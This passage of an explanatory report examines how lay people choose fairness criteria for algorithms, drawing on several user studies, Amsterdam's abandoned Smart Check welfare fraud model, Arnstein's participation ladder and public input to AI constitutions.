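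Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, studied criteria for groups instead. They had people choose between models that predicted crime or skin cancer, and inferred from those choices which criterion people preferred. The criteria were equal selection rates, equal overall error, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates (equivalent to equal precision). According to *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), people mostly preferred equal selection rates in both cases. The skin cancer result should worry supporters of participation, because equal selection rates would have harmed patients in the diabetes example.

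In 2020, Harrison and colleagues had 502 online workers compare imperfect models for granting bail. The workers tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but a sizeable minority strongly preferred the opposite.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Saxena and colleagues offered only rules for comparing individuals, and Srivastava and colleagues offered only rules for comparing groups, so neither study's participants could choose the rule that the other's preferred. The two studies also asked about different decisions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such experiments, cites research that found that views of fairness depend heavily on context. It also reports that some people think it unfair for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data at all, which they cannot express by choosing a criterion from a list.

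### Giving borrowers the developer's job

Before the negotiations described earlier, Luo and colleagues at the University of Glasgow and Fujitsu asked their 18 participants individually which metric they preferred. Six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency, both of which concern individuals, while only one chose equal error rates.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, let lay people make several choices that developers usually make. The 26 participants whose answers they analysed each spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a model that rated people's credit as good or bad. The model used 20 pieces of information about each person, taken from a German data set of 1,000 people. Participants chose and ranked the characteristics on which the model should not discriminate. They then paired each characteristic with one of eight fairness criteria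 or one of their own, and set the largest gap they would accept. Ten changed their rankings after being reminded that criteria can conflict.

AI researchers who use these data often check only age, sex and whether someone is a foreign worker. The participants each chose about six characteristics, and together they chose 19 of the 20. Fifteen wanted to protect people from discrimination based on whether they had a registered telephone, and ten were concerned about the purpose of the loan. Their 128 pairings divide as follows.

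| Criterion | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing only this characteristic leaves a person's rating the same | 31 |
| Participant's own | Usually two or more listed criteria together | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | People with good credit are equally likely to get a good rating in each group | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Selection rates are equal among people who are alike in, say, savings | 18 |
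| Consistency | Similar people get similar ratings | 18 |
| Equal error rates | Both kinds of mistake are equally likely in each group | 10 |
| Equal precision, or equal rates of wrongly giving a good rating | As named | 3 in total |
| Equal selection rates | The same share of each group gets a good rating | 0 |

No participant chose equal selection rates, the criterion behind the four-fifths rule and New York's audits, and almost nobody chose equal precision, which Northpointe defended. Twenty participants used different criteria for different characteristics. In earlier interviews about predicting child maltreatment, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found that people kept to one criterion whichever group they considered. But those interviewees had only three criteria to choose from and considered only a few legally protected characteristics, so they had less reason to switch.

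The popularity of counterfactual fairness does not settle the dispute over COMPAS. The researchers tested for it by changing one of a person's characteristics and keeping the rest the same. A model that never receives an applicant's age always passes this test, even if it wrongly rejects young people far more often than old people. The participants who chose counterfactual fairness mostly wanted irrelevant facts to have no influence. That is reasonable, but a developer who met this demand would still have to decide how to distribute the remaining mistakes.

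Participants also set strict limits. On average, they accepted a 3.2% gap in error rates between foreign workers and others, and a 6% gap for counterfactual fairness by age. Developers commonly allow about 10%, and the four-fifths rule allows 20%. The comparison is rough because these percentages measure different things. Participants gave up nothing by being strict, because their limits did not change the model. A borrower who learned that a 3% limit meant more refusals for reliable applicants might prefer 10%.

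Luo and colleagues left four of the people they recruited out of their analysis because those four thought fairness depended on using the right information about someone's ability to repay. Leaving them out made the analysis more coherent, but it also removed people who rejected how the researchers framed the choice.

### Writing new criteria

In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people what fairness meant to them and helped them turn their answers into tests of a credit model. The participants wrote 47 criteria.

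| How participants made the criterion | Criteria | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Used an existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Combined existing metrics | 8 | 6 |
| Wrote a new test of outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| Wrote a rule about procedure | 18 | 12 |

One participant adapted an existing metric to require that, among people with good credit, unskilled workers have the same chance of a good rating as everyone else. Another required that, among people with bad credit who wanted short loans, foreign workers have the same chance of a good rating as others. Of the 15 criteria that used an existing metric, only two concerned age or sex.

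Some of the 32 new criteria draw on existing metrics. Eight combine such metrics, and three of the six new outcome tests use the false negative rate, which experts already use but the participants worked out for themselves. Participants who combined metrics always wanted all of them satisfied at once, which may be impossible. One participant in the earlier credit study wrongly expected that satisfying one of two metrics would also satisfy the other.

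The 18 procedural rules differ most clearly from the usual criteria. Ten of them exclude certain information from the model, such as sex, foreign worker status or a telephone number. Others set how much a fact may count. One participant wanted credit history to count more than anything else, and sex and age not to count at all.

Rules that exclude a characteristic are easy to understand and check, but they can have unintended effects, as leaving race out of the diabetes model would have had. A panel that voted for such a rule would need to see who gained and who lost before making it binding.

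### Whether people understand the options

The participants who wrote their own criteria later averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a test of fairness concepts. Verheyden and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with FairAware, a tool that displays four fairness metrics for software that recommends jobs. They tested 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers.

| | Study of people writing criteria | FairAware study |
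|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 70 |
| Help | A researcher in the room | A tutorial and written explanations |
| Time | About 95 minutes | About 70 minutes, including 17 on the tasks |
| Test | Ten multiple-choice questions | Nine questions, six of them open-ended |
| Score afterwards | Mean of 88.9% | Median of 43.2% |

Multiple-choice questions are easier because people can guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. Personal help probably also mattered. The FairAware test was largely about the tool, since 72% of the marks involved the tool's overall score, a weighted combination of the four metrics, and only 16% were explicitly for knowing what the metrics mean. The low scores are therefore better evidence that people struggle with an unfamiliar dashboard than that they cannot understand a fairness criterion.

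Despite their low scores, 42 of the 70 participants correctly identified the group that the software treated worst on a characteristic they had chosen. Fourteen gave unclear answers, often naming "gender" instead of women, and 14 were wrong. People who spent longer on the task did better, but those who understood the tool better did not. Someone can therefore spot a disadvantaged group by finding the lowest score on a screen, but choosing a criterion is harder because it requires knowing what would happen to the other groups.

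People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Those more familiar with fairness metrics were more confident that they understood the tool (a correlation of 0.51), but the correlation between confidence and the test score was only 0.26. In a group discussion, the most confident person may therefore mislead the others. Verheyden and colleagues suggest checking people's understanding before deciding how much weight to give their opinions. Such checks seem a sensible way to decide who needs another explanation, but using them to weight votes is riskier, because a lender that wrote the questions could reduce the influence of borrowers it found inconvenient.

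### When groups differ to begin with

The impossibility theorems matter because groups have different base rates, but most of these experiments did not ask people to consider those differences. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*. They told 85 participants how accurately a model detected cancer when trained separately on each of two racial groups, then asked how fair it would be to use various models for both groups.

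In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B. Participants rated three options for the combined system:

- 88% accuracy for both groups
- 83% for both
- 88% for race A and 78% for race B

Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they had no information about the models. When the models' accuracy differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the option that kept the gap. Its lead over the compromise at 83% was statistically significant, but its lead over the option of 88% for both was weaker.

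That preference is odd, because raising race B from 78% to 88% would help its members without harming race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that 88% for both was achievable. Either way, asking people how fair a system seems is a poor substitute for asking which system they would want to use.

Participants considered the cause of the gap in results. They no longer clearly preferred to keep the gap when the group with better results also had 3 or 20 times as much training data. When the group with more data had worse results, they usually preferred to keep the gap, perhaps because a shortage of data could not explain that group's worse results.

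The researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for base rates because they thought base rates would confuse people. Participants did not know how common cancer was in each group, so the results cannot show whether people would accept unequal false positive rates when base rates differ, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. The participants were also unusual, because most came through technical mailing lists and similar groups, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale.

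### Learning a criterion from pairs of people

Another approach avoids explaining metrics altogether. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that people may be unable to define fairness but can recognise it in particular cases.

1. A participant sees the records of two people, such as two defendants, and decides whether they should get the same treatment, whether one should do at least as well as the other, or whether the model may treat them differently.
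2. Each judgement becomes a constraint. If the participant thinks defendant j should do at least as well as defendant i, then j's chance of a favourable prediction must be at least as high as i's.
3. Somebody sets a tolerance, γ, for small violations. If i has an 80% chance of a favourable prediction and j has 50%, the gap is 0.3. With γ at 0.1, the excess violation is 0.2.
4. Somebody also sets a budget, η, for the average excess violation across all the pairs shown. A violation counts for more if more participants made that judgement.
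5. An algorithm searches for the most accurate model that stays within these limits.

In symbols, h(i) is the model's prediction for person i, with 1 as the favourable result, and E is an average over a random mixture of models. The algorithm minimises the model's error rate, subject to

E[h(i) − h(j)] ≤ γ + α(i, j)

and

(1/m) × Σ w(i, j) × α(i, j) ≤ η

Here α(i, j) is the excess violation for a pair, w(i, j) is the share of participants who made the judgement, and m is the number of pairs shown. The algorithm finds the solution in rounds. In each round it trains a model, then raises the penalty on the judgements that the model violates. The final system is a mixture of the models from all the rounds.

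Jung and colleagues asked 43 undergraduates to compare pairs of defendants from the Broward County data. Each student saw 50 random pairs, with details such as age, race, criminal record and current charge, and decided whether the two defendants should be treated equally. The students did not see who was later arrested. Together they decided 1,432 times that two defendants should be treated equally.

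Respecting some students' judgements barely reduced the model's accuracy, while respecting others' pushed it towards guessing at random. The best unconstrained model was wrong about 32% of the time, and the strictest sets of judgements raised this to 50%. Students who imposed more constraints generally caused more errors, but the error rate still varied by nearly eight percentage points among students with about 16 constraints each. For the whole group, the researchers attribute the loss of accuracy to roughly a quarter of the judgements.

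The method lets people express a view that no standard metric captures. For example, a student who thought the police watched black neighbourhoods more closely could discount a black defendant's prior arrests. The method also leaves much of the power with its operator, who chooses which details appear on the records, sets γ and η, and decides that the model should maximise accuracy. A student who would rather release both defendants cannot say so, because jailing both would also satisfy "treat them equally". Students also cannot easily see how hundreds of separate judgements will affect each racial group.

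### Who writes the explanation

People choosing among fairness metrics rely on someone else's description of them, and that description can influence their choice. The lender in the first section could describe equal precision by saying that a refusal is equally likely to be justified in either group. It could also truthfully say that, under the same rule, reliable applicants in group A are four times as likely to be refused as those in group B. A borrower who heard only the first description would have little reason to object.

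Luo and colleagues gave all 26 participants in their study a plain description of each metric, with its strengths and limitations. The screen for conditional statistical parity also phrased the metric as the participant's own hope for how the system would treat people. This phrasing makes an abstract formula easier to grasp, but it also gives participants a reason to choose that metric. Since everyone saw the same explanations, the results can't show how many people would have chosen differently with other wording. Researchers could test this by giving randomly selected participants explanations written by supporters of rival criteria. A public panel could ask both sides to write the explanations, as voters in some referendums receive arguments for and against.

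Self-interest could also change the results. Luo and colleagues found that 13 of the 18 people who wrote their own criteria considered how the system might treat others, while five drew on their own disadvantages, including one who had previously been refused for being an immigrant. The researchers deliberately did not tell participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to think a system is fairer when it favours them. This is a good way to study impartial judgement, but the results are a poor guide to how people would vote if they knew which criterion would get them a mortgage.

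None of these studies gave developers and affected people the same task. The Glasgow researchers compared their participants with published accounts of what experts usually do. Part of the difference may come from the conditions, since the participants had up to two hours to think about fairness, without a deadline or a manager to satisfy. With the same time, engineers might also reject equal selection rates and worry about telephone numbers. The FairAware study found no significant difference in understanding between human resources employees and job seekers. This result gives some reason to doubt that deployers' staff are better qualified to choose, but it doesn't show whether the two groups would choose the same criterion.

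## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and the council that opposed it

The people in those experiments judged systems that would never decide anything about them. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam had more at stake. In 2021, the city consulted a council of recipients and advocates about Smart Check, an algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The council told the city to stop, but the city still tested the algorithm on real applicants.

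*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there have been few independent evaluations of the systems governments use. Amsterdam is an exception because it gave journalists its code and ran their tests on records that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which describes a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists had to trust the totals the city sent them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

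### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced, while the applicant waits for money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

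The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision.

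Officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that makes it easier to see how each feature affects a score.

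The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with migrants, the model could learn to do the same. The cases were also unusual because the city had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports compared the first model's treatment of applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

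| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

The model flagged about 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, and 177 of those flagged did not need investigating. It flagged about 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, and 137 of those flagged did not need investigating. A flag was therefore more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Anyone who judged Smart Check by equal precision, as Northpointe judged COMPAS, would have concluded that it was biased against Dutch applicants.

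The last row gives the opposite result because the groups had different base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of each group that did not need investigating, about 40% of non-Dutch and 53% of Dutch applicants, so the base rates were about 60% and 47%. Both are so far above 7% that the figures probably describe people caseworkers had already singled out, and the gap between the two rates may partly reflect the caseworkers' judgement.

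### Who chose the false positive share

City officials decided to equalise the false positive share, so that the city would wrongly investigate the same proportion of each group. They were concerned about the harm of needless investigations and wanted to spread it evenly. They rejected the measure in the last row because they thought it focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

The choice suits the harm they had in mind, but equal false positive shares can leave false positive rates unequal. If the city had brought the false positive share to 14% in both groups in these data, applicants who did not need investigating would still have faced a 35% chance of being flagged if they were non-Dutch and a 26% chance if they were Dutch. This is because the same share of mistakes would have fallen on a smaller part of the non-Dutch group. The problem would shrink in everyday use, since the two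 measures nearly coincide when almost nobody needs investigating.

Officials also decided which groups to compare. The city later told the journalists that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Lighthouse checked and found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents.

The people on welfare seem to have had no part in either choice. According to the city's own account on the website Open Research Amsterdam, the team presented them with the algorithm's purpose, its data and parameters, the bias analysis and the effect on staff's work. They could criticise the analysis, but the account does not mention anyone asking them which criterion it should use. That may have been a missed opportunity, because one of them, Anke van der Vliet, had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s and might well have asked how the model treated mothers.

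### The Participation Council's advice

Van der Vliet belonged to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives that advised the city on welfare. City employees presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" she told the journalists. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

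The council objected that using year of birth to predict fraud was discriminatory, and in response the developers removed age from the model. They also dropped other variables that might introduce bias and reduced the total number of variables.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to abandon the project, writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued." It argued that processing everyone's personal data to find fraudulent applications was disproportionate when only about 3% were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. A fairer model would not have met these last two objections. The council stopped taking part in the project.

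The city continued with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had approved. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system and members feared another scandal. He may have been right that their minds were made up. But people who have lived under investigation have grounds for distrust that a data protection officer does not, and the council members' arguments about privacy and proportionality did not depend on emotion.

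The elected city council had even less influence at this stage. The city told council members about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of work and in the month it planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. Officials had settled questions without the council that IJmker considered political, including "What is bias?"

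### Reweighting the data

In May 2022, two months after the Participation Council's advice, the city's analysts found that the first model was heavily biased against migrants and men. It wrongly flagged non-Western nationals at nearly twice the rate of Western nationals, and men at a rate 14% higher than women.

The analysts also tested the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

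To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. Among applicants who had not deserved it, the team did the opposite. This brought the two groups' base rates closer together in the weighted training data, so the model was less likely to treat features common among migrants as signs of error.

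The method nearly eliminated the gap in the false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. But it greatly widened the gap in how often flags were wrong, as expected from the conflict between the criteria. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew. The city had tried to correct only the bias against migrants.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, wrote to officials that the correction could hide other problems. A model might treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The city gave Lighthouse totals for only one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show whether the model did this. De Zwart's more basic objection was that past behaviour is not a legitimate basis for predicting what a citizen will do.

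De Koning concluded the opposite from the new results: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." In internal tests, Smart Check was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city announced in the Algorithm Register that it treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

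The strength of the 22% figure as evidence depends on the underlying counts, which the percentage does not show. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. If it had wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

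The published accounts differ on how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city reported that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications at the same time, which would have provided the best comparison. Lighthouse published the totals behind its analysis, which gives its account an advantage.

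The city could easily have fixed part of the failure by raising the cut-off, since a model trained on cases in which errors were common tends to flag too many ordinary applicants. Lighthouse had no similarly simple explanation for why the bias reversed. The case is therefore good evidence that passing a fairness test before launch does not guarantee fair results afterwards, but it does not show that a fair welfare model is impossible. The team wanted about another year to keep testing and refining Smart Check.

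### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to end the pilot, as De Zwart had recommended earlier that month. Groot Wassink's reason was that the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council endorsed the decision in April 2024.

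The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person.

Cancelling the pilot sent applications back to the caseworkers, whose mistakes had more often affected women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that fared worse in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was itself a decision, and that many of de Zwart's criticisms applied to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Their points are a strong objection to treating the cancellation as a victory for fairness, and they would count equally against a Participation Council veto in 2022. Van der Vliet did not dispute the bias in the existing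 process, which she said the council had always considered discriminatory.

She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on different problems, such as living costs that rose faster than benefits, the burden of documenting every change in one's circumstances, and officials who treated people with distrust. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

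### Whether the council had any part of the decision

The city ended the project, as the Participation Council had asked, but the timing suggests that the council's advice was not the reason. The city received the advice in March 2022, continued for 20 months, and stopped after seeing the pilot's results. The team had always known that the project would be cancelled if they could not correct the bias. If the pilot had looked fair, the city would probably have kept Smart Check, even though the council's objections about privacy and proportionality would have been just as strong.

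The Participation Council may have had some indirect influence. Open Research Amsterdam notes that the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council, and calls citizen participation crucial to the algorithm's development. Written opposition from recipients may also have made it harder for an alderman to defend doubtful results. The Participation Council could help improve the model, but it had no right to choose the fairness criterion or stop the city from using the model on applicants. This role counts as consultation on the ladder that scholars use to rank forms of participation.

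The elected city council had not debated the project before it was ready to launch. Although the alderman was accountable to the council throughout, it could not hold him to account for a choice it did not know about. This weakens one defence of the city, that 15 unelected people should not be able to overrule a government that answers to voters.

Amsterdam's general advice to project teams, in Open Research Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, is to be clear from the start about the scope of participation and what they will do with people's input. The guidelines acknowledge that a decision will sometimes go against that input. If the team had told the Participation Council in 2021 that the council could change the variables but not stop the project, its members could have decided whether three meetings were worth their time.

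### What has changed since

In March 2025 Bodaar ruled out any further use of AI to evaluate welfare applicants: "Niente, zero, nada." The national debate has continued, and in June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms (Van Trigt, 2026).

The city has done less about its caseworkers' bias. A draft letter from Groot Wassink to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, announced a trial in 2024 that would add random checks to those that staff make because something looks suspicious. This design is sensible because random checks can show how common errors are in each group, while checks based on suspicion reveal little about people nobody suspected. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

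The city has done more to address the distrust that advocates complained of. Dutch social security law counts every failure to report required information as fraud. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit Beleidsregels Handhaving, Participatiewet, IOAW, IOAZ en Bbz 2021* (2024) changed the city's enforcement rules so that a failure to report counts as a breach of this duty only if it is deliberate and intended to misuse benefits. An applicant who makes an honest mistake may gain more from this change than from a different fairness criterion.

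The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, two months after Groot Wassink announced the end of Smart Check. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) cited an evaluation that found the participation system was not functioning properly. Despite the timing, there is no evidence that the dispute over Smart Check was the cause. For the next year, the city instead consulted organisations that represented recipients.

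A new Advisory Council replaced it under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025). The city's executive must give the council timely information and expressly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but does not have to follow that advice. The executive appoints the members and the chair, and city staff help to write the advice according to the members' wishes. The stated purpose of this help is to relieve members of administrative work, but it also makes them more dependent on the government they advise.

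Former members of the Participation Council cannot join the Advisory Council. The stated purpose is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who gained experience from the dispute over Smart Check. In October 2025 the city opened seats to former recipients and experts, while aiming to keep at least six of up to twelve seats for current recipients or their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The Advisory Council can advise on plans and projects, including another fraud model, while the city is still preparing them, but the executive could launch the model against its advice.

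## Ways of transferring the decision

Amsterdam's new Advisory Council has only a right to be heard. Other arrangements give affected people a share of the decision or let them block a system. Researchers usually compare such arrangements on a scale from American city planning, Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks eight forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The right-hand column applies the ladder to a lender choosing a fairness criterion.

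| Rung | What citizens get | A lender's version |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Full charge of policy and management | Borrowers run the lender and set its criterion |
| 7. Delegated power | Most of the seats, or a veto | Borrowers hold most seats on the board that sets the criterion |
| 6. Partnership | Joint decisions under rules neither side can change alone | The lender and borrowers must agree on a criterion |
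| 5. Placation | A few seats, or a right to advise | Two borrowers join a board of ten |
| 4. Consultation | A chance to give opinions | The lender surveys borrowers, then decides |
| 3. Informing | Information, with no channel for a reply | The lender publishes its error rates |
| 2. Therapy | Treatment for their supposed faults | Refused applicants get a budgeting course |
| 1. Manipulation | A place on a committee that exists to endorse the plan | Borrowers appear in a brochure as "advisers" |

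Arnstein counted only the top three rungs as citizen power, because on the lower rungs, officials can listen to citizens and then do as they please. Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies by treating citizens as a single bloc. It therefore doesn't account for conflicts between groups of borrowers.

Arnstein's examples include Model Cities, a federal programme for poor neighbourhoods. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities shared significant power with residents, and in all but one of those, residents had angrily demanded it. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application unless they got time to change it. They won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their organisation and staff, and a right to hold up plans until the two sides settled their differences. The elected city council still had the final veto.

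### How much authority AI projects share

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research projects that involved the public or other stakeholders in designing AI.

| | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input on the type of model, its features, its objective or its cut-offs | 8 |
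| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |

Choosing a fairness criterion belongs with the choices in the third row, so at most a tenth of the projects involved participants in it. Of the 68 projects that asked about people's preferences or values, 57 did so only once. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but thought this was better than nothing. The zero in the table partly reflects how the sample was formed, since a community that rejected an AI project would not have produced a paper about designing one.

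People subject to a system's decisions are also less likely to take part than people who use those decisions. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how such projects recruit participants, found 24 papers that included users and 14 that included people subject to the decisions.

A newer collection looks more encouraging, though it includes only projects that documented some way for people to influence decisions, which excluded many of the weakest. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects and classified 39 as community-led, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. Mushkani warns that the collection is not a census. People most often helped to define the problem (85 projects) or took part in governance (72). They rarely took part in training the model (16) or developing it (9), which is when engineers usually build in a fairness criterion.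 *The Right to AI* (2025), which reviews nine examples, also found that many projects put sharing knowledge ahead of sharing power.

### Consultation and impact assessments

In a consultation, affected people may comment, but the deployer decides. An impact assessment adds a written account of a system's likely effects before anyone uses it. Under European data protection law, organisations must carry out such an assessment for high-risk uses of personal data and seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". A lender could comply by choosing equal precision, describing which applicants it expects to refuse wrongly, and replying to any comments. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had roughly this much influence over Smart Check.

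Consultation can still improve a decision. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed lessons in how to spend their money. According to Arnstein, the residents explained that these stores gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which few other places nearby would do. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

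The most common criticism is that participation serves as cover for a decision already made. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials presented a finished grant proposal to an angry crowd, then asked for a show of hands on whether people wanted a health clinic. A lender would learn equally little by asking borrowers whether its algorithm should be fair. Maas and Moreno Inglés warn that companies can use such exercises to make their plans look legitimate, and argue that people need to be able to refuse a system. Surveys can mislead even when the sponsor is sincere. Mothers in poor neighbourhoods kept telling researchers they most wanted small playgrounds, but Arnstein points out that nobody had told them free health insurance was a possibility.

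One reply is to make the influence traceable. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that would record what people contributed and how it affected a system, even when the system passes between vendors. The ledger would expose a sponsor that ignored everyone, but would not by itself reverse the decision. *The urban right to AI* therefore proposes backing consultation with rights to audit a system and conditions that automatically pause it.

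Courts could help enforce impact assessments of algorithms. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, compares algorithms with building projects, whose opponents in the United States can sue if the environmental assessment is inadequate. The threat of a lawsuit encourages developers and regulators to do the assessment properly, so few disputes need to reach a judge. Someone harmed by an algorithm usually lacks documents, may not have standing (the legal right to bring a case), and needs experts whose evidence the court will accept. Metcalf and colleagues want laws on impact assessment to remove these obstacles. A borrower could then challenge a lender that had skipped the assessment, though the lender would still choose the fairness criterion.

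### Public input to language models

Some AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a list of principles, known as a constitution, and the two organisations asked about 1,000 Americans to help write an alternative. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how an AI should behave and submitted 1,127 statements of their own. The researchers kept statements with broad support across groups with different opinions and turned them into principles. About half of these overlapped with Anthropic's own.

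Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

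OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. For its collective alignment project in 2025, it had more than 1,000 people around the world rank possible answers to contested requests. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some of the suggested changes and declined or postponed others.

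These projects changed what the companies wrote down and, in Anthropic's case, how an experimental model behaved. They did not transfer any decision rights, because each company wrote the rules of the exercise and decided what to do with the answers. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) lists Anthropic's project among the advances in participation but describes most such efforts as limited in scope.

Looking for broad agreement also works better for some questions than for others. Anthropic's participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty, so neither side's statement became a principle. People would probably also disagree about whether to require equal precision or equal error rates, so neither would become a principle. A statement that AI should treat everyone fairly would pass easily because it doesn't specify a criterion, but the developer would then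 have to choose one.

### Citizens' juries and assemblies

A citizens' jury is a small panel, usually chosen at random to resemble the population, that hears evidence for several days and then makes recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a larger version. Unlike most survey respondents, jurors have time to learn how each criterion would affect each group.

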